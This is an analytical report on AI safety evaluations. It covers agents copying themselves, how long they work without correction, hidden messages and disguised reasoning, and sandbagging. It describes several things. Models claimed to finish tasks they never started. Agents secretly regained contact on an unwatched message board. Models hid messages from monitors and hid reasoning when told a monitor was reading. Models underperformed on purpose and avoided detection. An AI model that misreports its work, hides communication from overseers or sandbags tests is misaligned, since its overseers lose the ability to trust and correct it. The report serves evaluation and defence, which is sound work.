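In 2025, AISI named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a goal, but warned that they are hard to build because real systems are so complex. None of the 2026 experiments meets all four conditions, so none would set off this tripwire.

Average scores on separate steps are a poor substitute for the success rate on the whole chain. They can overstate the danger, as with Opus 4.5, which averaged 78% but completed the chain in only 16% of runs. They can also understate it by counting a failed identity check against an agent that doesn't need to pass one. AISI also saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, or refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated. These failures lower the average but are weak evidence about what the models can do.

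Testing one model at a time can also understate the danger, since agents may share the work. Opus 4.5 started the software in 26 of its 37 runs, and GPT-5.4 got an answer from the copy in all 12 runs where it had started the software. If GPT-5.4 could have taken over from Opus 4.5 for the last step, the pair might have succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 16% for Opus 4.5 alone and 33% for GPT-5.4 alone. The true figure would probably be lower, because those 12 may have been the easier runs.

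An easy end-to-end test can give the first warning, because success under realistic defences would come too late to do so. On Palisade's easy test, Claude models' scores rose from 16% to 81% between two releases three months apart. If scores on a realistic test rise as suddenly, a developer that waits for the first success before improving its security may have only one release cycle to improve it.

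The developer also has to decide how many failures are enough to maintain the claim. If a model fails all 36 independent runs, about as many as Palisade counted for each Claude model, its true success rate could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs with no successes.

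## Unsupervised operation: how long agents keep going

A model that has copied itself onto someone else's machine has nobody to correct its mistakes, so how long the copy lasts depends partly on how long agents can work without help. People who cite figures on this often mix up three quantities. Task difficulty, which METR's time horizon measures, is how long the task would take a human. Running time is how long the agent works by the clock. Correction-free time is how long it works before a person has to redirect or rescue it.

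The three measures can differ widely. One coding project in May 2026, which cybertronai logged in detail, lasted 41 hours, including about 20 idle overnight. The person in charge typed 40 prompts, of which 32 were status checks, small clarifications or acknowledgements, and only 8 changed the direction of the work. During the hours of building, the person typed a prompt about every half hour but changed direction only about every two and a half hours. None of these figures measures how long a person would have needed to do the job.

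### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives detailed figures on turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of it. Anthropic concludes that models could already work alone for longer than people let them.

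Turn length is therefore a poor measure of an agent's limits. When a turn ends because the job is finished, its length doesn't show how much longer the agent could have gone on, and a better model may finish sooner. Faster output also shortens turns. Anthropic sells a mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes with no change in the work.

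Counts of human interventions are a closer measure of how long agents work without correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average fell from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic doesn't give the length of these sessions, so the counts can't be converted into hours. At OpenAI in 2026, people still intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

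People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are watching. On Anthropic's public programming interface, which customers use to build their own agents, a person had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People are thus least involved in the most complex tasks, and a 45-minute turn is already long enough for the kind of copying that took Palisade's agents 30 to 60 minutes.

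When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. In ordinary use, then, an agent that lacks something will often just ask for it, unlike the agents at OpenAI in July. But Anthropic counted only the stops, so the 12% leaves out any case where an agent found another way in and carried on.

### How an agent remembers

A model works from its context, the text it can take in at once, which has a maximum length. Whatever the agent reads or writes goes into the context, so a long job eventually fills it. The software around the model then drops or summarises the oldest text. To keep what it will need later, the agent writes notes to a file and looks them up when needed. It can also often see what remains to be done by reading the unfinished work, such as a half-written program.

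Agents can keep working long after they have written more than their context window can hold. In the Vending-Bench 2 test, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the context holds 69,000 tokens and the software trims it automatically, while the agent has tools for notes and reminders. In one run, the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens, enough to fill that context roughly 900 to 1,400 times.

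Developers can withhold memory between sessions by deleting a model's notes when each session ends. The next session then has to rediscover everything, which should keep a plan that needs several sessions from getting far. But a single session can be long. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes models that had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of time on specialised chips to design proteins against several targets in a single session.

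### Shops run by agents

Trials that last for months test whether agents make good use of their notes, and the early ones went badly. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI, set up a vending machine at Anthropic's offices with a Claude model in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that the business lost money at first, staff talked the model into steep discounts, and the model claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. At a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a kiosk and a second supervised it as chief executive. The pair still ruined the business, and Futurism lists a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish among the purchases.

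Results in simulation have since improved. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is the money it has at the end of the simulated year, averaged over five runs. On one version of the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with $7,204, ahead of GPT-5.4 with $6,144. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported a trial in which Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Three models competed in that trial and could email one another, so its scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

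Sonnet 4.6 also runs a real shop, which has lost money. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent built on the model, a shop in San Francisco, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. After five months, about $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales had brought in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for the use of the model, so an agent that had to pay for its own computing power from sales would have had nothing left for stock, rent or wages.

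Luna's most telling failure was losing track of an attendance policy it had written, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. They have also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

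In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent, Luna, writes that it makes most daily decisions alone and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or strategy is unclear. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but this one fits the other reports. The shop ran for five months, but it ran without correction for a good deal less time.

Short trials can miss this kind of failure. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) judged an agent-run café in Stockholm after two weeks, whereas Luna forgot a policy that was months old. Luna's record is good evidence that Sonnet 4.6 can't run a business for months without help, but weaker evidence about the best models of December 2026, which are considerably more capable.

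### Thousands of agents at once

The largest runs of 2026 were shorter but involved far more agents.

| Run | Agents | Running time | Human direction after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Repeated |
| OpenAI, Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | None described |
| Anthropic, DNA search | About 950 | 21 hours | None until the agents' report, according to Anthropic |

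The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the agents were monitored and isolated, and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents shared the work evenly, each wrote about 40 tokens a second for all 88 hours, so they were probably busy almost all the time.

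Staff guided the agents, however. They chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof that the flow stays smooth and others to look for a breakdown. When a smaller group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result. Partway through, staff switched the agents to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with other groups, including the one that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

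The Euler group had worked for about 50 hours before staff could pass on its result, so the Navier–Stokes proof came at most about 38 hours after that redirection. The Euler result may be better evidence of unsupervised work, because it took a hundredth as many agents and OpenAI mentions no help along the way.

Anthropic's agents searched DNA databases for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found one that sits beside a repeating pattern of DNA resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's scientists gave "only high-level direction", according to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). They only gave the first instructions and did the later laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

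SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the scientists' instructions suggested looking for unknown partner genes next to the enzyme, but did not mention repeats. Some agents supervised others, and a supervising agent sent another to examine the stretch of DNA where the pattern turned up.

Outside scientists doubt that the search involved so little human direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had unpublished work on the same system, suspects that considerably more human knowledge went into it than Anthropic's wording implies. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* also quotes the molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein, who points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise could have shaped the question even if no one intervened during the run. The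 agents may then have gone 21 hours without correction because experts had set the task up well, an advantage that an agent pursuing its own plan wouldn't have.

The 21 hours are also weak evidence of how long any single agent kept working. The whole run used about 210 million tokens, or 220,000 per agent, which averages three tokens a second over the 21 hours. Most of the agents must have spent their time waiting for searches or worked for only part of the run.

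### Agents denied memory and contact

In both projects, the developer supplied the computing power and let the agents communicate. OpenAI executives put the cost of their project in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A rogue deployment would have to find its own computing power, and Rein found only enough at Anthropic for about one copy of a frontier model. The agents' success with this support is no evidence that they would succeed without it. The effort OpenAI put into passing ideas between groups suggests that communication helped a lot, and that withholding it would slow agents down.

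Withholding memory alone looks much less useful. In the DNA search, no agent had to remember much, because the job was divided into small pieces and supervising agents kept track of the whole. If a developer deletes each agent's notes but leaves a channel between agents, they can keep a long plan there, much as OpenAI's agents kept notes on their message board. Supervising agents can also take over some of the correcting that people used to do. Developers therefore need to restrict both memory and communication between agents, and an inability argument that cites only one of these restrictions is weak.

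The need for some human prompts was never much of a barrier, because a simple program can send a prompt that only tells an agent to continue. R&D World quotes Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, telling developers to write "loops that prompt your agents". Agents may therefore need fewer human prompts because of better software around the model rather than a better model.

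### Measuring correction-free time

A useful measurement would count only the interventions that rescued or redirected the agent. It would also have to deal with runs that end early because the job is done. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when patients leave a trial, and their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, would work here. If *n*ᵢ runs are still going at the start of hour *i*, and people have to correct *d*ᵢ of them during that hour, the share of runs that would last *k* hours without correction is

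*S*(*k*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₖ/*n*ₖ)

Suppose that out of 100 runs, people correct 10 in the first hour and 60 finish at the end of it. Of the 30 that continue, people correct 6 in the second hour. The estimated share of runs that would last two hours without correction is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. This is lower than the 84% of runs that were never corrected, because most of those ended after one hour. Even 72% may be too high, because jobs that finish early are often easier, so evaluators should compare runs of similar difficulty.

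Deployment data can't show what withholding a tool or type of access achieves, because deployed agents usually have it. That takes an experiment in which one model attempts the same long jobs under four conditions: with notes that persist between sessions, with contact with other copies of itself, with both, and with neither. Each session would have to be too short to finish any of the jobs, and nobody would intervene. If the agents finish nearly as many jobs with neither as with both, the developer should stop citing those restrictions as a reason to think the model is safe. Evaluators would have to repeat the experiment for each new model.

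The published series measure other things. Vending-Bench 2, which has a public leaderboard, scores agents on money and gives them tools for taking notes. Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend its study of autonomy, but its later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct an agent. Outsiders can collect some of the data. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, measured the longest stretches between human inputs in Claude Code usage records. Anthropic can't measure even the running time of agents that customers build on its public interface, because it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session.

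## Hidden communication: whether models can pass messages unseen

A developer who takes away agents' notes and blocks contact between them must still let them produce work, such as code and reports. Other copies of the same model may later read that work. A model that could hide messages in it would regain contact with other copies, and some of its lost memory, through a channel the developer had approved.

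### What steganography would add

Steganography can let agents communicate privately over a monitored channel, but only if what one agent writes reaches the other. The sender and receiver also need a shared code, which is hard to agree on without earlier contact, although copies of one model might happen to settle on the same code.

When a monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the model can hide its reasoning only by writing text that looks harmless but still helps it work out its next step. This takes a different skill from passing a hidden message, because a message can be as short as a password, while disguised reasoning has to encode every step of a long calculation.

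A model can improve at controlling what appears in its reasoning without improving at hiding information in its actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has far more control over what appears in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one SHADE-Arena task, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra hid them less subtly, so a monitor watching only its actions caught it more often.

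Zolkowski and colleagues studied whether models can hide messages and reason in codes in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several papers in which models hid messages after prompting or training. Models could also reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text became more complex. METR's *Notes* describe similarly limited abilities. In August 2025, researchers there found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors. In October, they found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, although harder hidden tasks were easier to detect.

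### How much gets through

The capacity of a hidden channel is the amount of information that passes per message at a given chance of detection. A model that writes a password openly passes plenty of information but is easy to catch, and a monitor that flags every text catches everything but is useless. An evaluator therefore has to fix the monitor's false-alarm rate first, then measure how many bits the receiver recovers from each message and what share *d* of the messages the monitor catches. If a secret has *B* bits and each message carries *b*, the sender needs *B*/*b* messages. If the monitor's chances of catching them are independent, all of them get through with probability

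(1 − *d*)^(*B*/*b*)

A random password of 20 letters and digits holds about 120 bits. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of messages. If each message carries 12 bits, sending the password takes ten messages, and all ten get through unnoticed only 3% of the time. If one message can carry the whole password, the chance is 70%. A mediocre monitor is therefore a good defence only when the channel's capacity is low.

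*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models pass hidden messages. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash hid short messages in answers to ordinary requests, using six encoding rules. Each model, knowing the rule, then tried to recover the messages from its own texts. Earlier experiments had usually checked only whether the receiver recovered the message. This study also used a program to check whether the text contained the message at all.

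In 168 of the 7,200 texts, the model failed to read a message that was there. A low recovery rate can therefore understate how much a model has hidden. In 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini, the program found the message in patterns that the instructions had not specified. It found no such matches when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A monitor that looks only for known patterns could miss messages like these.

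The number of messages recovered depended heavily on which model received the texts. From the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. On a set of 72 texts, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57 when the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols, while GPT's rose from 16 to 30. An evaluator who had tested only Claude, without that explanation, would have concluded that almost none of the messages could be recovered.

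Recovery rates can also overstate capacity. When the researchers changed a single character of a hidden message, Gemini returned the original in 44 of 58 cases and the altered version in only four. It seems to have filled in the likelier message. A random password has no likelier version to fill in, so models may be worse at passing credentials than at passing ordinary words. Tailor and colleagues also measured capacity only in part, because they checked whether the message appeared openly in the text but not how often a monitor would become suspicious.

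Models can hide more information when someone trains them to. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), malicious models hid one bit in every token they wrote, so a 120-bit password would fit into a long paragraph. The paper also proves that much larger payloads can stay within the statistical drift that ordinary fine-tuning causes, which makes them hard to find by examining the text.

Developers can instead use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) tests probes with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At least one of two types of probe detected every model in the first stage of the experiment, even though the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks had fallen by only 0.8% to 6.4%. But the researchers had an unmodified copy of each model for comparison, which a developer wouldn't have if a model picked up the skill during normal training.

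Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what a text does for its reader. A receiver that knows the code and a sentinel, an equally capable model that doesn't, attempt the same task with and without the text. If the text improves their scores by *I*(rec) and *I*(sen), the steganographic gap is

Δ = *I*(rec) − *I*(sen)

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel both score 40% without the text, and with it the receiver scores 70% and the sentinel 50%. The receiver gains 30 percentage points and the sentinel gains 10. The 20-point gap is two-thirds of the receiver's gain, so the sentinel can't use two-thirds of the information that makes the text useful to the receiver.

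This method works even when the text is statistically identical to innocent writing. Most other methods need examples of innocent text for comparison, and nobody can be sure which examples of a model's reasoning are innocent. However, the evaluator has to choose a task in which the hidden content helps. It is also hard to choose the sentinel, the comparison model that is supposed not to know the code. A weaker model may get less out of plain text as well, which would look like a code, and another copy of the same model may know the code.

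### Whether models can disguise their reasoning

To look for disguised reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with paraphrases. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so it should destroy any code that depends on the exact words. Anthropic found that the model solved the problems just as well. It had trained the model heavily on maths, where a private code should be especially useful, and hopes the result holds more broadly.

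But the test used problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and thezvi objects that a model has nothing to hide there. The result is decent evidence against a private shorthand that a model develops to save effort, but weak evidence about a code it would use only to conceal something. Anwar and colleagues add that paraphrasing misses codes that survive a change of wording.

Anthropic also relies on this result when it judges that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be able to send complex plans to other instances through high-capacity steganography. It bases this judgement on its expectation, "without direct evidence", that the model doesn't generally put coded content in its output. A maths test is weak evidence for this claim. A direct test would have two instances try to pass a plan through monitored work.

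OpenAI tested disguised reasoning more directly in September 2026. It gave Astra software jobs, each with a secret maths problem, and told it to hide the answers in its code. Astra normally needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. It solved them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't conceal long reasoning in unrelated text, and that it could probably evade monitoring only on tasks that don't require written reasoning.

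*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes the second conclusion. A model could write out the innocent parts of a harmful plan and leave the rest unwritten, much as someone plotting a revolution can keep useful notes, such as train times, without writing anything incriminating. OpenAI's monitor was also looking specifically for irrelevant maths, whereas a monitor in everyday use wouldn't have been told what the secret task was.

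### Leaving things out

A model may not need a secret code if it can keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Researchers test this by giving a model a problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding a certain word. In early results, models were very bad at this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its output, as abhayesian notes in *abhayesian's Shortform*. The abstract of the paper behind these figures, on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that models had only slightly more control when they knew a monitor was reading.

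METR published evidence in April 2026 that models' poor control over their reasoning might not last. In *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability*, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four open-weight models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average success on a different set of instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Because the models needed so little training, it probably drew out an ability they already had. The study did not test whether the extra control helped the models evade monitors.

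OpenAI's models have since gained much more control:

| Model | Instructions about reasoning followed | Reasoning measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | All lengths |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% | All lengths |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | All lengths |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The first three figures, from Nishimura-Gasparian, aren't comparable with the last three, from OpenAI, because long reasoning is harder for models to control. In a separate test, AISI found that Astra followed the instruction 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward Astra for how its reasoning looked, but doesn't yet know what caused the increase. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Claude models previously had much more control than OpenAI's, so Astra was catching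 up on this measure.

Astra also used this control without being told to evade the monitor. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. Some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all, although in another experiment Astra got at least one act of sabotage past this kind of monitor.

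### Doing without written reasoning

In early 2026, METR found that the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks. Its evidence included four benchmarks on which models had to answer without reasoning first. METR also ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be, and concluded that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work.

That conclusion was weaker by September. AISI estimated that Astra had a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Think Fast* estimated a doubling time of about a year, and at that rate an increase of this size would take more than three years. AISI and *Think Fast* used different tests, and AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But even a much smaller increase would leave a monitor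 with less written reasoning to check.

Astra's design might be part of the cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method called recurrent depth, which reuses part of the model and lets it do some reasoning without writing it down. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the number of hidden steps Astra can take in sequence isn't substantially larger than GPT-4's. OpenAI doesn't think the design explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

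Outsiders can't check such statements unless companies publish the relevant figure. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes one, an estimate of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down. The estimate would give warning of a change in design before anyone had tested the model. But it wouldn't show how well the model used those steps, so developers would still need tests like AISI's.

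### Messages that anyone could have read

The OpenAI agents that regained contact in July 2026 made hardly any effort to hide their messages. They began each one with the same two letters, probably so that it would appear at the top of the list other agents saw. Wijk and colleagues could read the messages and the agents' reasoning, but often needed a lot of context to understand them. Agents also split about 6,000 files into hundreds or thousands of encoded pieces each, but the investigators could identify those too.

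The agents went unnoticed because nobody was reading the board. Let *r* be the share of messages that someone inspects and *d* the chance that the inspector recognises a forbidden message. Then *n* messages all escape notice with probability

(1 − *rd*)^*n*

Steganography reduces only *d*. For there to have been even a 50% chance that nobody would notice any of the July agents' roughly 70,000 messages and files, *rd* would have had to be no more than about 1 in 100,000. Anyone who read a few of the messages would probably have realised what they were, so *r* must have been close to zero. This calculation is rough because the messages weren't independent, but better steganography would have made almost no difference.

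Low steganographic capacity is weak evidence that agents are isolated, because someone must also check every channel the agents could use, and developers may not know about them all. The July agents had another message board running about five hours before the main one, and they exchanged some files through outside services. Readable records may also be too long for investigators to check in full. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents analyse the material from one incident.

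### Testing for contact by any route

A better indicator would measure how much information passes between agents that are supposed to be isolated, by any route, before someone acts on it. A developer could run the test in three steps:

1. Start many agents at once in a closed copy of the environment they normally work in, with the same tools and monitoring.
2. Give one agent a long random string that the others need for their tasks, and tell them all to share it however they can.
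3. Record how many of the others use the string, and how long it takes the usual monitors and staff to notice and stop them.

An agent has practically no chance of guessing a secret random string of 128 bits, so if it uses the string, information must have reached it. The evaluator can therefore detect communication without finding the message or breaking a code. Larger secrets, up to a whole file, would show how much can get through. The staff who respond to alerts shouldn't know about the test, since the July agents benefited more from inattention than from secrecy.

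Testers need to tell the agents to try to make contact, because the test measures whether they can. OpenAI already tests whether Astra follows unauthorised instructions from other agents on a message board it finds. That test is useful, but it measures willingness to cooperate rather than ability to make contact.

If a secret gets across and nobody stops the exchange within the time the safety case allows, the developer should stop claiming that its agents are isolated. If no secret gets across, the result applies only to that model in that environment, and a software update could open a new route. Steganographic capacity matters more once the developer has closed or is monitoring every route it can find, because hidden messages in approved work may then be the easiest route left.

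## Sandbagging and cheating: whether a low score can be trusted

Some people think that withholding tools and access still prevents catastrophe, and others think that capable models get around these limits. Both groups argue from test results. A third view is that once the tests stop being reliable, developers can no longer use them to argue that a model is unable to cause catastrophe, even if every score is still low. A developer who can't tell whether a low score comes from a real lack of ability, poor testing or sandbagging doesn't know what the model is unable to do.

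### Who has to prove what

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the main case that tests set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails might still pass with different prompts or supporting software.

In a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A developer who had set the danger threshold at 50% would have thought after the first result that they had a tenfold margin.

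Barnett and Thiergart think tests could, in principle, rule out misuse by people. Evaluators would only need to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, and they may have advantages such as permission to fine-tune it. A model acting on its own is a harder case, because it may use abilities that no evaluator found. The argument from withheld access is mostly about this case, so whoever claims the model is unable to do harm has the burden of proof.

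OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's test results as a lower bound that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might raise. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card is still too confident about some of the things Astra supposedly can't do.

Defenders of inability arguments can reply that no test can prove with certainty that a model lacks an ability, and that engineers deal with this through thorough testing and safety margins. METR argued this way when it concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and found no change in affordances, design or training that would affect the risk. Even the top of that range is far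 short of the weeks or months that AI research projects take.

This is a good reply as long as the errors are ordinary, such as a clumsy prompt or a missing tool. Evaluators know from experience roughly how much those can lower a score and can allow for it. But a margin gives no protection against a model that can deliberately score as low as it likes, so the reply depends on whether evaluators can detect or undo sandbagging.

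### Estimating what nobody has detected

Nobody can directly count the cases of sandbagging that go undetected. Researchers estimate how many they miss by making models underperform on purpose and seeing what share of those cases they detect.

Researchers usually study sandbagging with a password lock, which means they train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then compare its score without the password to its real ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) used several kinds of lock, along with plain instructions to answer badly, to make 48 underperforming models from three small open ones. It then compared each model's internal activity in its honest and locked states. The main tests were multiple-choice science questions, which are very different from the hacking and research tasks that matter most to safety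 cases.

### AISI's auditing game

AISI worked with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to test detection under harder conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and gave some of the five harmless quirks that might look suspicious. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the models' internal activity, then another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models.

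| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly at first and two by the end, when tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. In its first report, the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. It also misjudged Yew, which was a copy, padded to look bigger, of the small, honest model the team was using for comparison. Because the team expected a bigger model to do better, it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious.

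Probes pointed to deception in Cedar on many tests, but they also gave false alarms on other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Training worked much better. When the team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct answer to a test question, its scores rose above the level it reached with its password.

The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, the only tests on which Oak was underperforming. Training Oak on other tests made no difference, so the team became less suspicious of it, even though the original suspicion was correct. When the researchers later trained Oak on a single hacking demonstration, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

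Honest models sometimes improved after training too, by 10 points in one science test, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the developer needs the highest score anyone can get out of the model, whatever held it down before. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging instead of relying on detection.

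That is the best evidence that careful testing can meet the burden of proof, but it covers only some cases. Password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model has reasoned its way into. A model might also perform well whenever it can tell it is in training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Someone also has to supply a correct demonstration, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can do this for superhuman abilities, such as finding a type of security flaw that no human has discovered.

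The game also included too few sandbagging models to estimate a detection rate. The blue team caught one of the two in each phase, which is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 99%.

### Detection rates in 2026

Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who can't remember will score about as well as someone who guesses, so a person who scores well below that must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 right answers on average, and 17 or fewer less than 5% of the time.

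*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small language models that were told to underperform. The models tended to pick the same position in the list, whatever answer was there, rather than avoid the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats this lopsided pattern as a possible warning sign, but cautions that a more sophisticated model could produce a normal-looking one. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that the performance of probes varies from model to model and carries over poorly from one type of deception to another.

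Coding tests seem to resist sandbagging by some models, but evaluators can't count on this. In March 2026, *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* reported that models primed to think about being tested did worse on other kinds of questions, but on coding tasks they wrote in their reasoning that they meant to underperform and then produced correct code anyway. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't underperform on OpenAI's internal coding test even when told to, but Astra did.

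OpenAI published the most relevant detection rates in September. It told both models to underperform and avoid detection, and measured the share of deliberate failures that two monitors caught. One monitor read only the model's reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging. The other, which also checked the models' actions, was the first layer of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models in practice.

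| Test | Monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge (multiple choice) | Sandbagging monitor, reasoning only | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Dangerous knowledge (multiple choice) | First layer of the working monitor | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Coding | Sandbagging monitor, reasoning only | Did not underperform | 0% |
| Coding | First layer of the working monitor | Did not underperform | 2.1% |

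OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

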